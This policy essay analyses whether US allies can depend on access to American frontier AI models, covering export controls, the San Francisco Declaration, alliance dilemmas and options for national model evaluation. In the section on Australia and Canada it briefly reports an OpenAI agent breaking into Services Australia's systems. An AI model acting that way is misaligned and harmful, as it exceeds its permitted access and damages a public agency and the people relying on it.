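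Washington may sincerely promise dependable access and still have reason to break the promise later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes this problem, using patents as one example. A government promises inventors a patent so that they will invent, but once the invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could copy it. Inventors who foresee this will invent less unless something prevents the government from breaking its promise. In the same way, Washington gains from reassuring allies while they are choosing a supplier. Once they have built their systems around American models, it can restrict access, or threaten to, in a dispute over tariffs or chips.

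A simple model shows how much the risk matters. Let access be worth *b* a year, and let *r* be the discount rate, which reflects that a benefit next year is worth a little less than one today. Suppose access can end for good at any moment, with a constant yearly hazard *h*. The chance that it has lasted *t* years is e^(−*ht*), and discounting multiplies the benefit at that time by e^(−*rt*). Adding up the benefits over all future years gives a present value of

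*b* / (*r* + *h*).

The hazard therefore works exactly like an increase in the discount rate. With *r* at 5%:

| Yearly hazard | Average time until access ends | Present value of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never ends | 20*b* |
| 5% | 20 years | 10*b* |
| 10% | 10 years | 6.7*b* |
| 25% | 4 years | 3.3*b* |

Even a hazard of 5% a year halves the value of access, and one of 25% removes five sixths of it. If the ministry's new system costs 5*b* to build, it is worth building only if the hazard is below 15%.

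The June case was much milder than this because access came back. If the ministry had one 18-day shutdown every year forever, it would lose about 5% of the yearly benefit, and access would still be worth 19*b*. If the confusion and emergency work from each shutdown also wiped out a fifth of a year's benefit, the value would fall to about 15*b*. Interruptions like June's are therefore only a nuisance for record-keeping, whereas a lasting cut-off would be a disaster. The average loss is a poorer guide for a cybersecurity agency, which might be attacked during the 18 days without its best tool.

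Nobody can estimate *h* reliably from one episode. The directive also hit only two models out of many. The ministry needs access to some good American model, which is safer than access to any particular one. But officials who had assumed the hazard was zero now know it isn't, and the table shows that the first few percentage points cause the largest losses.

A fallback helps a great deal. Suppose the ministry keeps an open-weight model ready that would provide 60% of the benefit, and can switch to it at no cost. It then has 0.6*b* a year for certain, worth 12*b*, and only the remaining 0.4*b* is at risk. With a hazard of 25%, the total is 13.3*b*, compared with 3.3*b* without the fallback. Switching does have some cost in practice, but to gain as much by diplomacy, the ministry would have to reduce the hazard from 25% to about 2.5%.

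Joining American testing would be worth more to allies if it lowered their risk from export controls, but the evidence that it does is weak. Anthropic wrote that Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, yet the directive covering the model made no exception for British users. A few months later, the White House asked companies to withhold new models from AISI. Britain might have fared worse without the institute, but no public evidence suggests so.

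### The longer record on chips

Allies have more experience with American controls on chips, and the record of those controls is mixed. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, could buy advanced chips with few limits. China and other countries under American arms embargoes still could not buy them. All other countries faced caps, including Poland, Portugal and 15 other members of the European Union.

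Companies were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The formal repeal came only in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that nobody ever enforced the rule. The repeal was good news for Poland, so unstable policy doesn't always hurt allies. But anyone planning a data centre there faced a cap, then a promise not to enforce it, and then 18 months in which the cap stayed in the regulations.

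American policy towards China has been harder for allies to accept. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking machines after American lobbying, and Washington kept pressing them for more. Dutch and Japanese firms gave up sales in one of their largest markets. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told the American company Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. Three months later Washington reversed itself, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25% share.

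This can be coherently defended on the grounds that a chipmaking machine helps China make its own chips for years, while an Nvidia chip keeps Chinese companies dependent on an American supplier. A Dutch official could accept that argument and still object that the Netherlands gave up sales for a common policy, which Washington then relaxed for its own company in return for money. An ally that aligns its controls with American ones therefore has no assurance that the United States will keep them.

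The November 2026 rule is stricter on China again. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule can also apply to chips already installed. If a data centre in Osaka takes on a large Chinese customer next year, it will need American permission, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

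Close allies can still buy advanced AI chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this the good news for data centres in allied countries, though they will have to show suppliers who their customers are. Britain, Japan and the Netherlands were in the favoured group in January 2025, and the November rule leaves them off its list of risky destinations. The closest allies have therefore had fairly steady treatment on chips from two very different administrations, but no similar record exists for models.

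### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the day Commerce released its rule, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All nine partners belong to Pax Silica, which began in December 2025.

The signatories declared that they would protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure together. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that they also pledged to help enforce each other's rules against "undue access, influence, or control". This is a useful step towards aligned export controls for Washington, but the published accounts mention no promise about access to American models in return.

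Nobody seems to have signed since. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still counted ten signatories on 3 December. Pax Silica itself is much larger, with 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan after its June summit, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Most members therefore have not signed the declaration, and neither has the Netherlands, whose chipmaking machines matter most to any control on chips.

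Three of the nine partners had reason to feel badly treated that same day. Commerce's rule listed Singapore as one of five countries where the risk of chips being diverted was higher than normal, and required a licence for advanced chips sent there unless the recipient was an American company. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also imposed a licence requirement on the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved organisations, and excluded Israeli chip designers from a simplified procedure open to designers in closer partner countries.

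Washington may have had good grounds, because Singapore is a trading hub and trading hubs attract smugglers. Still, a government that signed in the hope of easier access to chips got a new restriction on them. Under the rule, the Commerce Department may also downgrade the status of a country that tolerates evasion.

The two policies came from different parts of the American government. The State Department convened the signing. The Commerce Department said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the administration. An assurance from American diplomats may therefore be worth little if the officials who write the controls haven't agreed to it.

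The declaration could still become useful. Its signatories plan five working groups, including one on AI security, and discussed what the groups might deliver over the next six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). A signatory could ask the AI security group for a rule on how much warning allies get before Washington cuts off access to a model. Sharaf, the Emirati assistant foreign minister, had told Axios in the summer that he wanted trusted partners included in the process, "rather than having something that gets imposed."

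### Promises that are hard to take back

A remedy for unreliable access is only as good as it is hard to revoke.

| Remedy | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|
| Statement or declaration | A new statement |
| Notice period in regulations | An amended regulation, or a declared emergency |
| Standing licence | A decision by Commerce |
| Exemption in a statute | Usually an act of Congress |
| Treaty | Withdrawal by the president, usually after a period of notice |

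Statements are worth having mainly because they are easy to ask for. When a White House official assured allies in June that there was "an open line of communication", the models were still switched off.

In the model above, with a 25% hazard, six months' notice adds only about 0.4*b* to the value of access. The main benefit of a notice period is that it gives users time to switch, so a bank could test a replacement before losing the original. But Washington would certainly insist on an emergency exception, and the June directive, which allowed 90 minutes, would have fallen within it. Commerce can also change its regulations quickly, as it did in November, when the new rule took effect on publication and the public could comment only afterwards.

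A standing licence would let a named ally or agency use a model without applying each time. The US can withdraw such permissions, as it did with two South Korean chipmakers. In October 2023 the Commerce Department gave Samsung and SK Hynix open-ended permission to send American equipment to their chip factories in China. In August 2025 it announced that it would revoke the permission at the end of the year, and it later introduced annual approvals instead. The companies, which had invested billions in those factories, had four months' notice of the revocation.

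Exemptions written into law last longer. Canada's long-standing exemption from American arms export licensing existed only in regulations, and in 1999 the State Department cut it back sharply because it feared that weapons technology was leaking. It restored most of the exemption in 2001, after Canada tightened its own controls. Australia and Britain got a stronger exemption through AUKUS, their defence partnership with the United States. In December 2023 Congress required the exemption for both countries once their export controls were comparable to American ones, and it took effect in September 2024. Approved organisations in the three AUKUS countries can now trade most military technology without a licence.

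A president could not easily abolish the AUKUS exemption without Congress, but the State Department can add to the list of technologies excluded from it. The exemption covers military items, whereas the Commerce Department controls commercial products such as Fable 5, so allies would need a new law for AI models. Australia had to pass stricter export laws to qualify. A similar bargain for AI would give Washington the aligned controls it wants and give the ally a legal exemption that does not depend on goodwill.

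Treaties are poorly suited to frontier models, although they look like the firmest promise the United States could make. The defence trade treaties it signed with Britain and Australia in 2007 came into force only in 2012 and 2013, while several generations of frontier models can appear in a single year. Presidents have also left treaties without asking Congress, as Trump did in 2020 with the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights.

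The most practical first step is probably narrower than any of these. Commerce's letter of 26 June showed that it can exempt named organisations from a control on a model. Allies could ask it to agree in advance on a list of exempt organisations that includes, say, ENISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, so that any future directive does not affect their defensive work. Commerce could still remove an agency from the list, but singling out a friendly cybersecurity agency would be harder to explain than a general ban.

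### Why Washington wants to keep its discretion

American officials have good reasons not to limit their own freedom to act. A dangerous weakness in a model may become known only after the model is released, and any delay gives attackers more time to exploit it. If Amazon's method had worked as the government seems to have feared, giving allies two months' notice would have been absurd. Allied users would have been among the victims, so they also benefit if someone can act quickly.

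Officials may also be unable to give their reasons without revealing how they learned of a threat. And fixed exemptions attract people who want to exploit them. If every British company could use a restricted model freely, a hostile government would set up a British company to get access.

Discretion also helps Washington bargain, because it can reward allies that align their controls and press those that don't. Allies like this use of discretion least, and it works partly against American interests. An ally that expects pressure will invest less in American technology, just as Kydland and Prescott's inventors invent less. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity executive, said in June that even American companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware.

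The emergency argument justifies a fast decision, but not an indefinite or unexplained one. It also fits the June directive poorly, because a weakness that attackers can exploit is dangerous regardless of their nationality. If Anthropic had been able to tell which users were foreign nationals, a ban on them would still have left an American criminal free to use the model.

Both leading developers want a settled procedure. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but asks for a process set out in law. OpenAI, which had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, said such arrangements should not become "the long-term default", according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

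Congress could let Commerce suspend a model for everyone immediately, but make the suspension lapse after 14 days unless Commerce gave its reasons to a court and to cleared officials from affected allies. In June, that deadline would have fallen on the 26th, the day Commerce began restoring American organisations' access, so the limit would have constrained the government very little. It would not have helped with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI held back without any public order. A law that protected allies would also have to cover non-public requests.

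## How the balance differs between governments

No law of that kind exists, so allies have to decide how closely to tie themselves to American testing without knowing what they will get back. Members of military alliances have long had a similar problem, which Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described as a tension between the fear of abandonment and the fear of entrapment. A state that keeps its distance from a partner risks abandonment, in which the partner leaves the alliance or withholds support. Committing firmly reduces that risk but usually increases the risk of entrapment, in which the partner pulls the state into a conflict over interests it doesn't share, or shares only in part.

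### The dilemma applied to model testing

In model evaluation, abandonment means Washington or a developer withholds a model or a finding when the ally needs it. Entrapment means the ally ends up carrying out an American policy that suits it badly. For example, the ally's chipmakers might give up Chinese customers to support a common policy that Washington later relaxes, or its regulator might come to rely on American results and lose the staff who could have checked them.

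Weaker allies have more reason to fear both abandonment and being drawn into a partner's conflict. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) explains that a strong ally can usually refuse to join a partner's quarrel, whereas a weak one can neither stop its partner nor easily replace it. In the late 1950s, Japan worried that the American military bases it hosted would draw it into a conflict with the Soviet Union or China, but its treaty gave it no way to influence what the United States did.

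Bargaining power depends on who needs whom more. Before the First World War, France strengthened its alliance with Russia by promising more, and its ties with Britain by getting Britain to promise more. Snyder attributes the difference to France being the more dependent partner in the first relationship and the less dependent in the second. In AI, a country that supplies essential chipmaking machines can ask Washington to commit first, while a country that only buys models will usually have to make the first promise. Snyder also observes that a state has more leverage over its ally when its own commitment is vague than when it is firm. A government that matches American export controls before asking for access to models gives up much of its leverage.

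The theory fits model testing imperfectly. *How to entrap your protector* notes that a growing number of scholars consider the danger of entrapment exaggerated, and an ally could leave a voluntary testing arrangement more easily than a war. Lost export sales are harder to recover, though. The theory also implies that loyalty protects an ally from abandonment, but it did not in June 2026. That month's cut-off reportedly reached all of America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*.

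### Three documents and ten signatories

Governments revealed a good deal about their positions in the autumn of 2026, when they could sign three documents on AI within eight weeks.

In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), issued on 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission called on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access. They also asked governments to coordinate standards and UN members to explore a new international institution. The statement is not binding and sets no technical thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

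On 9 November, six governments and ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron had organised. It commits them to a common approach to evaluating advanced models and to better early warning. The United States did not sign the Paris Call, but it did sign the San Francisco Declaration, the American-led pact on AI supply chains that followed on 15 November.

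| Government | September call | Paris Call | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No | No | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | No | No |
| Japan | No | No | Yes |
| South Korea | No | No | Yes |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | No |
| Australia | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | No | Yes |
| India | No | No | Yes |

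The table lists the governments that signed each document at its launch, and the first two documents remain open to new signatories. Australia, Singapore and the UAE backed mandatory testing in September and still signed the American declaration in November, so Washington evidently did not consider the September call disloyal enough to exclude them.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has cooperated most closely with American testing. AISI tests models jointly with CAISI and gets early access to models from developers. Britain has little need to decide whether to accept American results in domestic law, because British law does not require developers to submit frontier models for testing.

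Britain has stayed close to Washington on international agreements. In February 2025 both governments declined to sign a statement on inclusive AI that 61 countries signed at a summit in Paris, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. The British prime minister's spokesperson said only that the government would sign initiatives in the national interest.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, wants Britain to act as an "honest broker" on AI. But a person familiar with his government's thinking told Politico that the government feared formal agreements could alienate the White House, as mitk.am relayed in September. In the same article, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has represented Britain in UN work on AI, worried that France, Canada and the EU would push Britain aside if they could. So Britain risks losing its standing with the White House if it moves closer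 to these allies, and vice versa.

Britain's caution gave it limited protection. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI in the same week that Britain stayed off the September call. The damage was partial. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had still tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

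Burnham has tried to reassure Washington while working with others. On the day in September that he proposed global AI standards at the United Nations, he also planned to announce a defence partnership on AI with the United States. A British defence taskforce and the American Department of War's AI office would work together to deliver compatible military systems faster, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. Peh and colleagues expect a weaker ally to behave this way, seeking support elsewhere while visibly showing loyalty so that its partner doesn't think it is leaving.

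### The European Union

The EU has sought early access to American models for defence but has refused to change its laws in return. In July 2026 an EU delegation visited the United States to settle the scope of a technology dialogue that would cover frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told Axios that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation."

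That refusal still allows most kinds of participation. The Commission could receive findings, test jointly or accept an American laboratory's measurements without changing the AI Act. It would have to refuse access offered in return for weaker enforcement.

The EU's size is less useful when its members act separately. Germany's chancellor signed the September call, but the leaders of France, Italy and Poland did not, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. France then organised its own meeting. The EU has the strongest legal powers over developers of any government in the table, but the news site Arab48 found no official EU representative on the list of participants. A company that dislikes the Commission's terms may find a national government easier to deal with.

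### Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands

Japan prefers technical cooperation to common rules. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, attended the Paris meeting and called for more exchanges between countries on assessing risks, but said states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). She did not sign the Paris Call, although the Japanese developer Sakana AI did, as Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) reports.

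Japan and South Korea each signed a technology agreement with the United States in October 2025 that included cooperation between CAISI and their own AI safety institutes. Both also signed the San Francisco Declaration. South Korea has passed its own AI law, so it is not relying on the United States to set the rules.

The Netherlands did nearly the reverse. It signed both calls for stronger oversight but not the American declaration, even though its restrictions on chipmaking machines already go a long way towards aligned export controls, the last form of participation. It has received no special place in the testing in return for these restrictions. Whatever the Dutch government's reason for not signing the declaration, doing so kept its commitment vague, which should help it bargain.

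All three have more cause to fear entrapment than Britain does, because American policy towards China costs their companies sales.

### Australia and Canada

Close intelligence ties did not exempt Australia and Canada from the June cut-off, though they probably helped in other ways. Both countries have officials cleared to read classified findings, and both have institutes in the international evaluation network. These institutes are smaller than Britain's and have turned to it for help. Canada's agreed a partnership with Britain's in June 2025 (Shamir and Khullar, 2025, *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*), and Australia's did so in May 2026.

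The prime ministers of Australia and Canada both signed the September call. Anthony Albanese had a particular reason to sign, since he disclosed the OpenAI agent's break-in at Services Australia that week. Australia then signed the San Francisco Declaration, but Canada signed the Paris Call.

Canada can keep slightly more distance because it has its own developer, Cohere, which also signed in Paris. Cohere's models are less capable than the best American ones, but a Canadian ministry could use them for ordinary work if it lost access to the American models. Mark Carney is willing to accept American leadership while diversifying, which is sensible for a country that can't be sure of either option.

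### The United Arab Emirates, Singapore and India

The United States has no mutual defence treaty with the UAE, Singapore or India. It can't abandon them in Snyder's strict sense, because it has made no alliance promise to break. They have to offer something Washington wants now in return for its cooperation.

The UAE offers money, energy and land. It held the first meeting of a joint AI working group with the United States in April 2026, and it is the site of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus, according to The National. It has asked for trusted partners to have a say in controls on AI. Once American companies run important data centres in Abu Dhabi, they will want their government to stay on good terms with the UAE, just as they want it to stay on good terms with countries that supply their chips.

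Singapore has sought a role in evaluation. It belongs to the network of government institutes, exchanges technical findings with Anthropic and signed the September call for mandatory testing. India has committed to less. It signed the 2025 Paris statement and the San Francisco Declaration, and it announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, but it signed neither of the autumn calls. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* does not list India as a member of the evaluation network. India may reasonably expect developers to come to it because its market has 1.4 billion people.

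### Three strategies

A government can join American testing while building little capacity of its own, build its own capacity and stay outside, or build enough to join on better terms. A rough calculation helps compare these strategies. Let *v* be the yearly value of participating and *e* the yearly loss from meeting Washington's conditions, such as lost exports or weaker laws. A team of evaluators costs *c* a year and is worth *s* a year even if the country never joins. The country's chance of admission is *p* without the team and *q* with it.

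| Strategy | Expected yearly value |
|---|---|
| Join and build little | *p*(*v* − *e*) |
| Build and stay outside | *s* − *c* |
| Build enough to join on better terms | *q*(*v* − *e*) + *s* − *c* |

Staying outside makes sense only if *e* exceeds *v*, so that joining costs more than it brings. Otherwise the country should try to join, and it should build first if

(*q* − *p*)(*v* − *e*) + *s* > *c*.

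In words, the evaluators must earn their cost through the better chance of admission plus the work they would do anyway.

The European Union is the large regulator. It needs evaluators to enforce the AI Act, so *s* exceeds *c* whatever the Americans do, and joining while building little evaluation capacity of its own would be a mistake. It still has to decide whether to join as well. If Washington offered joint tests and shared findings and asked only for secrecy, *e* would be small and the EU should accept. If Washington demanded changes to European law, the Commission would do better to stay outside and use its own powers to test models on sale in Europe, although it would lose information about models that American companies keep in the United States.

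The Netherlands supplies chipmaking machines, so Washington already wants its cooperation on export controls, and having its own evaluators would do little to improve its odds of admission. The Dutch can also rely on the EU's AI Office for much of the testing. They could therefore join with only a small team that can read an American report critically. The conditions Washington sets matter more. Suppose participation is worth €50 million a year to the Netherlands, and new restrictions on chipmaking machines would cost Dutch companies €200 million a year. Accepting both would leave the country €150 million a year worse off. If Washington would settle for a promise to keep the existing restrictions, the Dutch would give up almost nothing new.

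The Dutch choice would change if the United States again exempted its own companies from the common policy, as it did with Nvidia's chips. Dutch restraint would then reduce sales without holding China back as much as intended, and the government should withhold further cooperation until the terms improve. Japan and South Korea could bargain in much the same way, but they have no AI Office to borrow from, so they need larger teams of their own.

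Take a small ally with five million people, no AI institute and a tax office that runs on an American model. Ten evaluators and their computing might cost it $3 million a year. Suppose their work on open-weight models is worth $2 million, and participation would be worth $10 million at no significant further cost. The team must then raise the ally's chance of admission by more than 10 percentage points to pay for itself. If the team would raise that chance from 10% to 30%, the ally should build the team first. If the chance would rise only to 15%, the ally should ask to receive findings and send one or two people to train at AISI.

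The answer depends on whether a small, good team changes how Washington or the developers treat a country. The evidence that it does is weak so far, as Singapore's lack of priority access suggests, though a team with a speciality might do better.

These figures are all illustrative, and the calculation treats admission as all or nothing. In practice, a government can get findings without early access. It should repeat the calculation for each form of participation, because the results may well differ.

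### Pooling tests without Washington

Several small teams could also work together. In April 2026, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would cooperate on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She said many countries wanted to learn from AISI's test of Mythos. AI Frontiers suggests that middle powers align their evaluations and incident monitoring, and gain leverage by agreeing on common procurement standards. It cites the Eurofighter Typhoon, a combat aircraft that four European countries developed together, as a model for more ambitious projects.

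Money would be a minor obstacle. If ten governments contributed $10 million each, the pool would be ten times what CAISI received for fiscal 2026. Joint purchasing could also give governments considerable leverage, because a developer might ignore one small health ministry that asked for test results, but not ten that refused to buy without them.

The pool would have trouble getting unreleased models, because the White House can persuade American developers to wait. The Paris Call helps slightly, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it and agreed to allow some independent testing. Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Libnanews reports that non-sensitive results would go into a public directory, but that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties. American signatories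 would still have to obey a Commerce Department directive.

Membership is another difficulty. Britain has the best evaluators outside the United States, but it attended the Paris meeting without signing. If it shared with a pool the findings it gets through early access, it might breach its agreements with developers, but withholding them would give the other members less reason to defer to it. Britain also coordinates the existing international network, which includes CAISI, and is unlikely to want to drive the Americans out.

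A modest pool could avoid most of this by choosing work that needs no American consent. Members could build simulated networks together, test open-weight models from China and France, and examine American models as soon as they went on sale. Sharing the work of building tests would save small institutes a great deal. The pool would be a poor substitute for pre-release access, but it could continue if the US stopped cooperating, and Washington would have little reason to object to it.

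### Britain's plan for the G20

Burnham wants something much larger. At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, he promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when it formed small working groups to agree on principles that each country would then apply, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

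He gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes a proposed "Manchester Compact" with four safeguards. People should stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should assess how well companies manage those risks, and the public should benefit. Burnham hopes leaders will agree to it at their Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. He also said AISI would propose technical standards for discussion before the Miami summit in December 2026, at which Britain takes over the presidency from the United States.

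There is some demand for this. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who helped launch the September call, said he hoped Britain would take up the subject during its G20 presidency because the G20 is more focused than the UN. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called in November for more international cooperation to test new models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

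But the plan needs both the United States and China to agree. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, reports that people close to the talks are thinking about a "coalition of the willing" that would start with the countries that are ready. Politico expected Britain to avoid any substantial step at Miami and to begin private talks instead.

The G20 can adopt a text without the United States. Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* recounts that leaders issued a declaration covering AI in Johannesburg in November 2025, although the United States stayed away and declined to join it. A G20 text on model testing would be much less useful than one on financial regulation. In 2008 every large economy had its own banks to regulate, but almost all frontier developers are American or Chinese. If each country applied G20 testing principles only to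 its own developers, most governments would have very little to apply them to. They could still set conditions for models sold in their markets, as the EU does.

The timetable is also slow. Open-weight models follow the best closed ones so closely that attackers may be able to download something as capable as today's best models before the leaders meet in Manchester. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until then, according to HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*.

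AISI's technical standards could be more useful than the compact. An institute in Seoul or Ottawa could adopt a good British method for testing agents without any leader having to sign an agreement. A shared method would also make American results easier to check, which would help even the allies that Washington admits.

### What Washington objects to, and what it needs

The United States objects to foreigners setting rules for American companies. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said the administration was troubled by reports that other governments were "tightening the screws" on American technology firms, and added that "America cannot and will not accept that". In September 2026 Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

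There is a reasonable argument behind this. Governments with no frontier developers would help write the rules, while American companies would bear most of the cost. If several countries could each delay a release, Chinese competitors would gain time, and in the G20, China would help set the standards. The argument is good against a foreign veto over American releases but much weaker against foreign testing, because people in Australia or Japan bear some of the risk when an American model can break into their governments' systems.

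American officials are open to some international arrangements. Vance said in the same speech that the world needs international regimes that foster AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in Macron's meeting in November even though the United States did not sign. When the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, it said that "no nation can secure the foundations of the SI era alone" (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI).

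That statement was about supply chains, but the same is true of testing. CAISI is small, and AISI has found weaknesses in American models that developers then fixed. American forces and intelligence agencies also exchange information with allied ones, so an attacker who broke into a ministry in Canberra could reach American secrets. Washington defended its September request as a way to secure its own systems first, but if allied systems also hold American information, a long wait for allies leaves that information at risk.
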